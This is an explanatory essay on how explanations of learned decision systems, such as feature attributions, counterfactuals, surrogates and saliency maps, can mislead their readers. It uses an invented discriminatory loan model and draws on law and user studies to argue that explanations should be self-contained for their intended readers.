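# Explanations as a means of judging whether learned decision systems are safe, fair and reliable

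## What is an explanation of a learned decision system, and who needs one?

A learned decision system is a computer system that turns inputs into decisions using a rule that an algorithm derived from data. In a conventional program, a person writes the rule. Lenders use learned systems to grade loan applications, doctors use them to help with diagnoses, and some courts have used them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of these rules are far too large for anyone to read. *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. People who have to judge such a system therefore often work from an explanation, which is a statement, picture or simpler model that shows a person why the system decides as it does.

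In finance, at least, explanations are already routine. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms using AI had some method of explaining it. But 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI they had, largely because outside suppliers had built it. On those figures, at least about one firm in seven had a method of explaining its AI but still only partly understood it.

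### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a learned system by counting its mistakes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A learning algorithm takes a set of past cases, each with features, such as an applicant's income, and a recorded outcome. It returns a predictor, a function *b* that gives an outcome *b(x)* for any set of features *x*. The developers then run *b* on test cases and calculate the test accuracy, which is the share of cases where *b(x)* equals the recorded outcome *y*.

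A small invented loan model shows what that number can miss. The model computes

score = 2 × income − debt − 2 × district

and approves the loan at a score of 1 or more. Each input is 0 or 1. Income is 1 if the applicant earns a lot, debt is 1 if the applicant has heavy debts, and district is 1 if the applicant lives in district A. Each input is 1 for half of all applicants, independently of the other two.

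Suppose the bank trained this model on the past decisions of loan officers who approved everyone with a high income except residents of district A. The model reproduces those decisions in every case, so its test accuracy is 100%. That accuracy doesn't show that it is fair to refuse people because they live in district A. Guidotti and colleagues warn that the records people leave behind may contain human prejudice, and that a model trained on them may inherit it.

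It would be hard for the bank to test for fairness as well, for reasons that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) explain in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. People want learned systems to be safe and non-discriminatory as well as accurate, but such goals "often cannot be completely quantified". Nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Developers cannot optimise a system for a goal they have not fully stated, or check the system against it. The remaining option is to examine the system's reasoning and judge whether it is sound.

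Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and include it in their calculations. Incompleteness introduces an error of unknown size, because the statement of the problem omits something that matters. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a medical system that optimises treatment for cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. Such a system could do very well on its own measure and still serve patients badly.

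Doshi-Velez and Kim state some limits to this argument. A system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if long study and use have given people good grounds to trust it. They include aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need none, so even a safety-critical system can sometimes do without an explanation. The argument also assumes that people who cannot list in advance everything that fairness requires will still recognise a breach when they see one. This is plausible for the loan model, where a bank that never thought to forbid the use of "district of residence" may well notice the −2 once it is written down. It is less obvious for a system with thousands of inputs. Even where the assumption holds, it helps only if the explanation accurately describes what the system does.

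### Two demands and four principles

Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. They also note that such definitions rest on the unstated assumption that the terms of an explanation need no explanation themselves.

An accurate proxy needs high fidelity, which means that the explanation closely matches what the system does. (Language-model researchers call this faithfulness, and measuring it is a separate problem.) Accuracy measures how well a model's output matches the recorded outcome, while fidelity measures how well the explanation matches the model's output, right or wrong. A faithful explanation describes the model rather than the world, so if the model is bad, the reasons it gives will be bad too. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out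 in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are separate questions. For some applicants, the answer to the first is that they live in district A, which may have no bearing on the second.

Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader understands an explanation. Researchers have mostly estimated it without asking any readers. In the work that Guidotti and colleagues surveyed, they usually measured the explanation's size instead, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a decision tree or the length of a rule. Few of the works took the reader's expertise into account, and none reported real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Size is a rough guide at best, because a three-line formula that is easy for an engineer can baffle an applicant.

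Three years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a longer list of requirements in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The first principle, Explanation, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second, Meaningful, requires that the intended readers understand the explanation. The third, Explanation Accuracy, requires that the explanation correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process behind it. The fourth, Knowledge Limits, requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

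Two of these principles, Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy, restate the 2018 demands for comprehensibility and fidelity. The principle called Explanation sets no standard of quality, so a system could satisfy it with reasons that are false and unreadable. Knowledge Limits is the only substantive addition, and it concerns the system more than the explanation. Phillips and colleagues imagine a program that names bird species and is given a picture of an apple. It should answer that it can find no bird. The loan model has no such safeguard and returns a score for any three digits, including those of applicants quite unlike anyone in its training data.

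Fidelity and comprehensibility can conflict, and Phillips and colleagues accept that designers will have to trade one for the other. Their example is a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it is a poor account of their reasoning, but people can act on it within seconds. An engineer looking for a fault in a system needs an accurate account more than a quick one, and will put up with pages of technical detail.

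Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary for explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) pointed out that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although conference papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, found that researchers still used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues try to separate two of the words, using "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. But they note that a 2023 NIST document assigns "how" and "why" the other way round. So when a supervisor asks a bank for an "explainable" model, it is unclear what would count as one.

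### One refused applicant, several explanations

An applicant with a high income, no heavy debt and a home in district A scores 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, and the bank refuses the loan. How could the bank explain the refusal to the applicant, or to anyone else who asks?

The bank could show the formula. Its loan model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough to be its own explanation. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers generally recognise three families of interpretable model: decision trees, rules and linear models. The loan model is linear. Anyone who works through the eight possible applications will find that the bank approves everyone who has a high income and lives outside district A and rejects everyone else, so debt affects the score but never changes a decision.

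Most complex systems cannot be understood directly, so their developers turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods need no access to a system's internals, because they work by sending it chosen inputs and examining the outputs. People disagree about whether developers should use an opaque model and explain it afterwards, partly because some hold that an interpretable model must give up accuracy. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) reports research in which interpretable models performed about as well as opaque ones in many settings, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applications. The case for post hoc methods is stronger for photographs and free text, which are not structured in this way.

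Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation accounts for the behaviour of the whole model. An interpretable model provides both, since a reader can study its formula or use it to calculate one applicant's result. Post hoc methods are usually designed to provide one or the other.

The most common kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. In the Bank of England's survey, 72% of firms using AI ranked features by importance and 64% used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. The method reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected score,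 and averages each input's shifts over every possible order.

For a linear model, each input's attribution simplifies to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this rule along with the general formula.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
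| Income | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Debt | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| District | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The average score is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Knowing the applicant's income raises the expected score to 0.5, knowing that the applicant has no heavy debt raises it to 1, and knowing the address lowers it to 0, the score the applicant got. The attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. They depend on using the average as the point of comparison. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends this choice as reasonable for linear models, though less so for others.

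When a system is not linear, a method called LIME can still produce local weights. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's details, records the system's response to each, and fits a small linear model to those responses. The weights describe how the system behaves for applicants similar to this one and may be wrong for others.

The bank could instead give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The same application from outside district A scores 2, and the bank approves it. No other single change would help, because the applicant's income and debt are already as favourable as the model allows. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different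 one in future. A counterfactual need not disclose how the system works, so it also appeals to companies that want to keep their systems secret. In this case it makes the refusal clear and gives the applicant grounds to contest it, but the applicant would have to move out of district A to get a different decision in future.

The usual post hoc way to explain a whole model is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The developer trains the surrogate to reproduce the system's own decisions, whether or not they were right. A surrogate limited to a single condition might be "approve if income is high". That rule agrees with the loan model on six of the eight possible applications, but it would approve the application in question, which the model rejects. A partial dependence plot, another global tool, shows how the average output changes as one input varies. For this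 model, it would show an average score of 0.5 outside district A and −1.5 inside it.

All of these explanations are correctly calculated from the same three weights, but they leave quite different impressions. The attribution lists two points in the applicant's favour and one against. The counterfactual includes only the district. The surrogate omits the district, so an auditor who saw only the surrogate would not learn that the address matters.

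A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image or the words in a text that contributed most to the output. A concept-based explanation uses terms that people already know. TCAV, for example, tests how much a concept such as a colour influenced an image classifier. An explanation by training example identifies the training cases that are most similar to the present one or that most influenced the decision.

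### The readers and their decisions

Liao and Varshney list five groups who want explanations. For the loan model, the developers must decide whether it has faults to repair. The bank's managers must decide whether to deploy it, and the loan officer whether to follow its recommendation on a particular application. The refused applicant must decide whether to contest the refusal or change something and apply again. The regulator must decide whether the model complies with the law.

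*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) instead divides the people with an interest in explanations into four communities: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Users include everyone affected by a system's use, so an insurer's staff, director and clients all belong to one group. That seems too coarse for judging fairness, because the director and the clients may want opposite things from the same explanation.

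Even one person's needs change over time. A doctor starting to use a system that predicts patients' risks wants an overview of it, and later wants to know why it rated a particular patient as it did. For this reason, Liao and Varshney prefer to start from users' questions. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine categories. A feature attribution can answer "Why this decision?", and a counterfactual can answer "How could I get a different one?" An account of the system's reasoning can't answer some of the other questions, which are about its performance or training data.

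The scope of the explanation people need also depends on the decision they have to make. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly suggest that anyone looking for bias needs the general pattern, while anyone who has to justify a single decision needs the reasons for that decision. They add that the time available matters, since someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a person investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

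Martens and colleagues conclude that no explanation is good for everyone, and they give examples of poorly matched explanations from credit scoring. In one, a bank sends a rejected applicant a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. In another, the bank gives a precise counterfactual and thereby discloses an income threshold it wanted to keep secret. They also count at least five purposes for explanations, and these can conflict. One is to reveal faulty reasoning so that people can correct it, and another is to make people more willing to adopt the system. A persuasive explanation can increase adoption whether or not it is true, so it matters who chose the explanation and for what purpose.

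The applicant usually has the least say in that choice, and lawmakers have begun to intervene. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. These requirements would help an applicant whose file contains the wrong address, but if the file is correct, the applicant cannot tell from the data alone which entry led to the refusal.

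European law requires more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit standing too low. The court held that the company behind the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone does not meet that standard, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. A bank therefore could not just send the applicant from district A its scoring formula, but sending the counterfactual might be enough.

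## Why should an explanation need no further interpretation?

The loan model's own formula is as accurate as any account of the model could be, but the Court of Justice of the European Union would not accept the formula alone as an explanation for a refused customer, who would still have to work out what it meant. Guidotti and colleagues remarked that definitions of interpretability assume that the concepts in an explanation are "self-contained". They don't discuss this assumption further, but it is important because when it fails, people have to interpret the explanation themselves.

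An explanation is self-contained for a reader who can understand its terms, point of comparison and scope without a second explanation. Otherwise the reader has to interpret it, and any judgement of the system depends partly on an interpretation that nobody has checked.

### How a correct explanation can lead to a wrong verdict

A second applicant from district A has a high income but also heavy debts. This applicant scores 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, and the bank refuses the loan. The attributions, calculated as before, are +1 for income, −0.5 for debt and −1 for district.

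The bank refused this applicant because of the address. The same application from outside district A scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the bank approves it. An auditor could miss this by reading "district −1" as the penalty for living in district A. Adding the point back gives a score of 0, which is still too low, so the auditor would conclude that the bank would have refused the applicant anyway. The −1 is relative to an average over all applicants, half of whom live in district A, so it is only half of the difference that a different address would make.

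The bank's arithmetic was correct. The attributions would have passed a fidelity test, because they add up exactly to the gap between this applicant's score and the average. The error arose when the auditor guessed what the −1 was relative to, and the auditor's finding depends on that guess as much as on the attribution.

The bank could explain the explanation by adding that the −1 is relative to the average score. That leaves open whether the average is of this year's applicants or of the people in the training data. Each answer may contain another term to interpret, and the process stops only when the auditor already understands the terms of the latest answer. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) reports a similar definition, in which an explanation should answer "why" questions until nobody can ask any more. But this auditor had no questions, and someone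 who fills a gap with a wrong guess may not notice the gap.

### What readers have to supply

A bare attribution leaves at least five things open.

| What may be missing | What a reader of "district −1" has to guess |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the terms | Whether "district" is where the applicant lives, works or was born |
| Reference point | Whether the comparison is with the average applicant, a successful one or someone outside district A |
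| Units and direction | Whether the 1 is a point or a percentage, and whether a lower number is bad |
| Scope | Whether the figure holds for this applicant or for everyone |
| Omissions | What score the bank requires, and what it did not consider |

Readers need some technical knowledge to understand even a simple model, and few loan applicants have it. Sokol and Flach count a linear model with a reasonable number of features as transparent, but they add that its reader must know what a coefficient means, why the features need to be on a common scale, and how correlations between features affect the weights.

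The choice of reference point can change the numbers in an explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, ask of every claimed contribution, "compared to what?" For a word in a document, the natural comparison is the same document without the word. But a lender's model accepts only applicants with a valid salary, so a salary has to be compared with some other salary, and it is unclear which one to choose.

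The loan model has the same problem. Suppose the bank compared the first applicant, the one with no heavy debt, with the average successful applicant instead of the average applicant. Everyone it approves has a high income and lives outside district A, so income would now contribute 0 instead of +1, and district would contribute −2 instead of −1. Both sets of attributions are correct, but a reader would conclude from the first that a good income partly made up for a bad address, and from the second that income made no difference.

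Readers also need to know which cases an explanation covers. The district attribution is +1 for an applicant outside district A, so anyone who assumed it was −1 for everyone would be wrong about half of all applicants. The risk is greater with approximations such as LIME's local weights. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know it fails at very large and very small scales. They argue that people must know where an approximation is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain before they can rely on it. To someone who does not know these limits, the approximation is "at best" incomprehensible and at worst misleading.

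Omissions are hard to notice because nothing points to them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American courts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that seriousness alongside the score themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes seriousness will leave it out of the decision.

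### Rewriting "district −1"

How could the bank turn "district −1" into something that the first applicant can use? It could begin with the term itself: "Home address in district A: −1". Then it could add the units and the direction:

> Because you live in district A, your score was 1 point lower. A higher score is better.

This is easier to read than the original but more misleading. Most people would take it to mean that the same application from elsewhere would have scored 1 point more, which is the auditor's mistake again. The bank could add that the comparison is with the average applicant, but a person either lives in district A or does not, and nobody has the average address. A more natural comparison is with the same application from outside the district. That changes the number as well as the words:

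> Because you live in district A, your score was 2 points lower than it would have been at an address outside the district.

The applicant still can't tell whether those 2 points mattered. For that the bank has to disclose the score, which was 0, and the pass mark, which is 1. The scope is also missing. The bank refuses everyone from district A, which is worth knowing for anyone who plans to apply again. The letter could now read:

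> We refused your loan because our records show that you live in district A. Your application scored 0 points, and we lend at 1 point or more. The same application from outside district A would have scored 2 points, and we would have approved it. Changes to your income or debts would not help, because nobody in district A can score more than 0. You can contact us if our record of your address is wrong or you want to contest this decision.

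The bank could keep adding detail, so it needs a reason to stop here. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, offer one through the example of someone asking why a car is red. The answer could be that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it, or that the dealer had no other colour. All three are reasons, but which one works as an explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. A physics teacher wants the wavelengths, while police looking for a blue car with the same number plate want to know that someone painted it. Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason explains something to a person only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets that person act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. If the bank tells a refused applicant only that the algorithm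 said no, that may be true, but it doesn't help the applicant decide what to do.

The letter meets this standard because the applicant can check the address on file, contest the rule, or at least avoid wasting effort on earning more. A bank engineer trying to repair the model would find the letter much less useful than the three weights.

The letter now gives a counterfactual and a general rule about district A instead of the original −1. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour counterfactuals partly because they can be exact, so the reader doesn't need to know the limits of an approximation. But they warn that a single alternative may not be one the reader cares about. If the bank had sent only the counterfactual, the applicant might have gone on hoping that a better salary would help.

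### Saliency maps and internal features

A picture can be harder to interpret than a number because it looks as if it needs no interpretation. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps from the same image classifier. The maps look essentially the same, although one highlights the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other highlights the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

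If people see only the husky map, with the dog's face highlighted, they will probably conclude that the classifier recognised the face. But the map shows only which part of the image mattered, and the viewer has to guess what the classifier did with that part. The flute map also highlights the face, and nobody would conclude from it that the classifier recognised a flute there. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which can make the maps for different labels similar, and that researchers who demonstrate these methods often show only the map for the correct label. The husky example shows that a map can look convincing without distinguishing a sensible reason from an absurd one, though one photograph can't establish how often maps for different labels look this similar.

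Saliency maps also depend on a reference point, which viewers rarely see. Nobody can remove a pixel from an image, so methods that test a pixel's importance have to replace it with something else. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the effects of two replacements. With plain grey, pixels that were already grey appear to have no effect. With a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours, the classifier appears to ignore colour and use only fine texture.

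The gap is wider still for explanations in terms of a neural network's internal features, the many intermediate values it computes between input and output. These features are learned in training and have no names. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper mainly by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, argues that such features can't form part of an explanation until someone has explicitly tied them to concepts from the field in question. It contrasts them with the rules of older expert systems, which a specialist could read and correct directly.

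A doctor learns nothing from being told that a scan was rated high risk because "feature 212" had a high value. An engineer might look at the scans on which feature 212 is highest, see that most of them show scarring, and label the feature "scarring". The doctor can now understand the explanation, but its meaning comes from the engineer's label. If feature 212 also responds to marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, the doctor will believe that the system detected scar tissue when it may have detected only those marks. The doctor can't notice this because the engineer has already interpreted the feature. So a label can make an explanation easier to understand, but it doesn't make the explanation safer to rely on unless someone has tested the label.

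### Three objections

Sokol and Flach's account of explanation implies that no text is self-contained for everyone. They summarise it in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

"Transparency" here is information about the system, and the vertical bar means "given". Understanding comes from reasoning about that information, given what the reader already knows. A small decision tree therefore explains a decision to people who know how to follow its branches and what its features mean. Others may misread it. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical training took the feature at the top of a tree to be the most important.

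This is a good objection to any demand for explanations that presuppose nothing, but we can demand instead that an explanation be self-contained for a particular reader. The bank knows who will open its letter. "District A" is probably clear to someone who lives there, although a regulator in another country would need a map. The bank can't establish that the letter is self-contained by examining the text alone, since that depends on who reads it.

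Sokol and Flach suggest testing readers with questions instead of asking whether they understood the explanation. People tend to believe they understand things better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The bank could ask a few applicants whether a higher income would have changed the decision, and whether a different address would have. The auditor would have answered the second question wrongly, which would have revealed the mistake.

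Another objection is that fuller explanations are harder to grasp. The letter is far longer than "district −1", and some people have very little time. Delseny and colleagues consider a driver who must suddenly take over from an automated system. The driver needs to know what the system could not handle and what actions are available. Explaining the system's internal logic might even do harm by slowing the driver down.

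But a self-contained explanation need not be complete. Delseny and colleagues point out that people can predict the path of a falling ball without knowing general relativity. A description can be short, leave out most of the mechanism and still require no guesswork for its purpose. The warning "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" requires none from people who know what action to take. The bank's letter is longer than the attribution, but it leaves the applicant less to work out. To get the same information from the attribution, an applicant would need to know the weights, the averages and the pass mark, and then do the calculation.

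The objection has more force when a system uses hundreds of inputs, because any readable explanation must then leave some of them out. People also explain events selectively. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review of research in philosophy and psychology which found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking out one or two causes. Sokol and Flach describe how software could select what to show from a decision tree that is too large to read. It could search the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and show the reader only how the two cases differ.

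A selection can also conceal relevant facts. The surrogate "approve if income is high" needs no interpretation, but it omits the rule about district A. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever chooses an explanation can use the choice to discourage people from contesting a decision. Making an explanation self-contained does not prevent this, and a clear, plausible half-truth may well deceive more people than a confusing table. A reasonable test is whether the omitted facts would change the reader's conclusion. Only someone who knows the system can apply that test, so the people who supply the explanation must be responsible for applying it.

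The last objection is that a conversation may serve people better than any fixed text. Guidotti and colleagues themselves write that an explanation people can query is more usable than a fixed one, although they cite no experiment. The history of expert systems gives this claim some support. Delseny and colleagues recount that these systems ran on rules a specialist could read, but users still could not follow a decision because there were so many rules and the way the system selected among them was so obscure. Restating the rules that had applied did not solve the problem, so developers turned to dialogues in which users could ask "what?", "why?" and "how?" and explore the information on their own.

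Dialogue lets readers choose the comparison that matters to them. An applicant might want to know why the bank refused her and approved her brother, and no standard letter would cover that. But dialogue helps only with gaps that the reader notices. The auditor who took −1 to be the full penalty had no reason to ask anything. The reader also has to understand each answer. A language model could hold such a conversation, but its answers might not be true. Dialogue therefore works better as an addition to a self-contained explanation than as a replacement for one. It would help most if the system also asked questions to test whether the reader had understood.

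These objections leave a narrower demand, that an explanation should let its intended reader make a particular decision without guessing at anything that could change that decision. Someone should test this on real readers. An explanation that meets the demand can still be false, but one that fails it may lead the reader to the wrong decision even if it is perfectly faithful to the system.

### Legal standards for an intelligible explanation

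Courts have had to decide how much a company must tell someone about an automated decision. In the Austrian phone-contract case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that assessed the customer's credit, sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Viennese court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong. It made her credit standing look very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

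A reader can't use a statement like "equal weighting". The bank in the loan example could truthfully write that it gives income and address equal weight, since the weights are 2 and −2. The applicant would not learn from this that the address counted against the application, or that it settled the outcome.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed a much fuller disclosure. The company would have to give the customer the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own score, so that she could check the other information.

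The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. It reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their point of view on a fully automated decision and contest it, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows, and that they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons. The court also compared translations of the regulation's phrase "meaningful information". In some languages the adjective is closer to "useful" or "relevant", in others to "important", and in English and German it can also suggest "intelligible". The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

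This is close to demanding a self-contained explanation that the affected person can use to contest the decision. The loan formula is simple, with only three weights, but the applicant would also need to know two facts that it leaves out, namely that the bank records district A as 1 and requires a score of 1. The court also required the explanation to describe the procedure the company "actually applied", which is a demand for fidelity.

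These two requirements conflict in practice. Most customers would have found the expert's list difficult to understand, but it was meant to let the customer verify what the company told her. A short letter is easier to understand but harder to check. The court's ruling on confidential material partly resolves this conflict. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A specialist could then examine the formula even if the customer receives only a summary.

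Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *EU AI Act*) gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who followed the model's recommendation. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

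It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the new timetable, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes credit scoring.

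In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues found that US law varies a great deal in when it requires human decision-makers to explain a decision. It is fairly consistent about the content, which should show how far a particular input influenced the outcome. They consider an explanation useful if it answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. The rewritten loan letter answers all three, but the attribution "district −1" answers only the first. A reader who tries to infer the answer to the second question from that attribution may get it wrong, as the auditor did.

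In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to entitle refused credit applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. This is better than telling applicants only that an algorithm refused them, but specific reasons can still leave them unsure what the problem was. If a bank correctly gave "place of residence" as its reason, an applicant might still think the problem was a recent move or a rented flat.

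## What do readers wrongly infer from explanations?

The auditor who misread "district −1" is fictional, but real people make the same kind of mistake in experiments. Researchers show participants explanations they know to be accurate, or whose contents they chose, so any wrong conclusion must come from how people read them.

### Four accurate explanations, 200 readers

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicated information, which an explanation conveys, from unspecified information, which is relevant but can't be worked out from the explanation, though people may think it can.

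The researchers recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each participant worked with one of two models that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). One model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum, like the loan model's score, into a probability, and the other was a decision tree. Both were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure that the models' explanations were faithful.

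Every participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient so that nobody could carry knowledge over from one to the next.

| Explanation | What it showed | What it left open | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface, a chart of predictions as two features vary | How those changes affect one person's result | Whether these two features matter most | 85% |
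| Feature importance, a bar chart | How much the model relies on each feature overall | Whether a feature raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would alter one person's result | Whether the features in it matter most | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | How the model reaches its results | The combined impact of features | 50% |

For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. For the decision surface, one possible statement was that raising this person's glucose to 135 would change the result from low to high risk, which participants could check on the chart. The other was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors, which was impossible to infer because the chart showed only those two.

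With all four kinds of explanation, participants did worse on questions the explanation left open than on questions it answered. On the open questions, they did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the third expected from guessing. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

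The importance chart shows how easily this can happen. For the logistic regression, the researchers ignored the sign of each weight and scaled the sizes to add up to 1. The same calculation for the loan model gives 0.4 for income, 0.2 for debt and 0.4 for district. These numbers are correct, but someone could conclude from them that living in district A helps an applicant as much as a high income does.

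Xuan and colleagues concluded that the explanations people found easiest were also the most misleading. Participants understood the decision surface and the importance chart best and rated them easiest, but over-interpreted both significantly more often than the counterfactual. They understood the model itself, shown as a raw formula or tree, worst of all, yet were not significantly better at recognizing its limits than those of the two easiest explanations. Making an explanation harder to read therefore does not prevent people from misreading it.

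Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. On questions about information the explanations showed, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. On questions the explanations left open, people who wrongly thought they had an answer were more confident than people who saw that there was none, but only for the importance chart and the model itself. The other two explanations showed no significant difference. Asking readers how sure they are would therefore not identify the ones who had misread a bar chart. An ordinary comprehension test wouldn't either, because people who scored well on the information shown were no better at noticing what was missing.

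The study has some weaknesses. The statements differed between explanations, so some may have been harder than others. People also tend to assume that a quiz question has an answer, which may have made participants reluctant to choose "cannot infer".

### Highlighted words

People can misjudge even what an explanation shows directly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested saliency maps in which a deeper red marks a word that mattered more to the model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each had been to a system that classified the sentiment. The researchers assigned the colours at random so that they could separate the effect of a word's colour from those of its other properties.

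Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people did broadly follow the map. But ratings were also affected by several things that should have made no difference. They rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They were lower in long sentences and rose slowly during the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones, which suggests that participants were partly judging which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they found it hard to see why a full stop would matter.

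The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 English-language participants and attributions from a real model. Word length was the only irrelevant factor that affected ratings in all three studies. Sentence length and presentation order affected them in only the first two. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the colour of adjacent words also influences how people rate a word.

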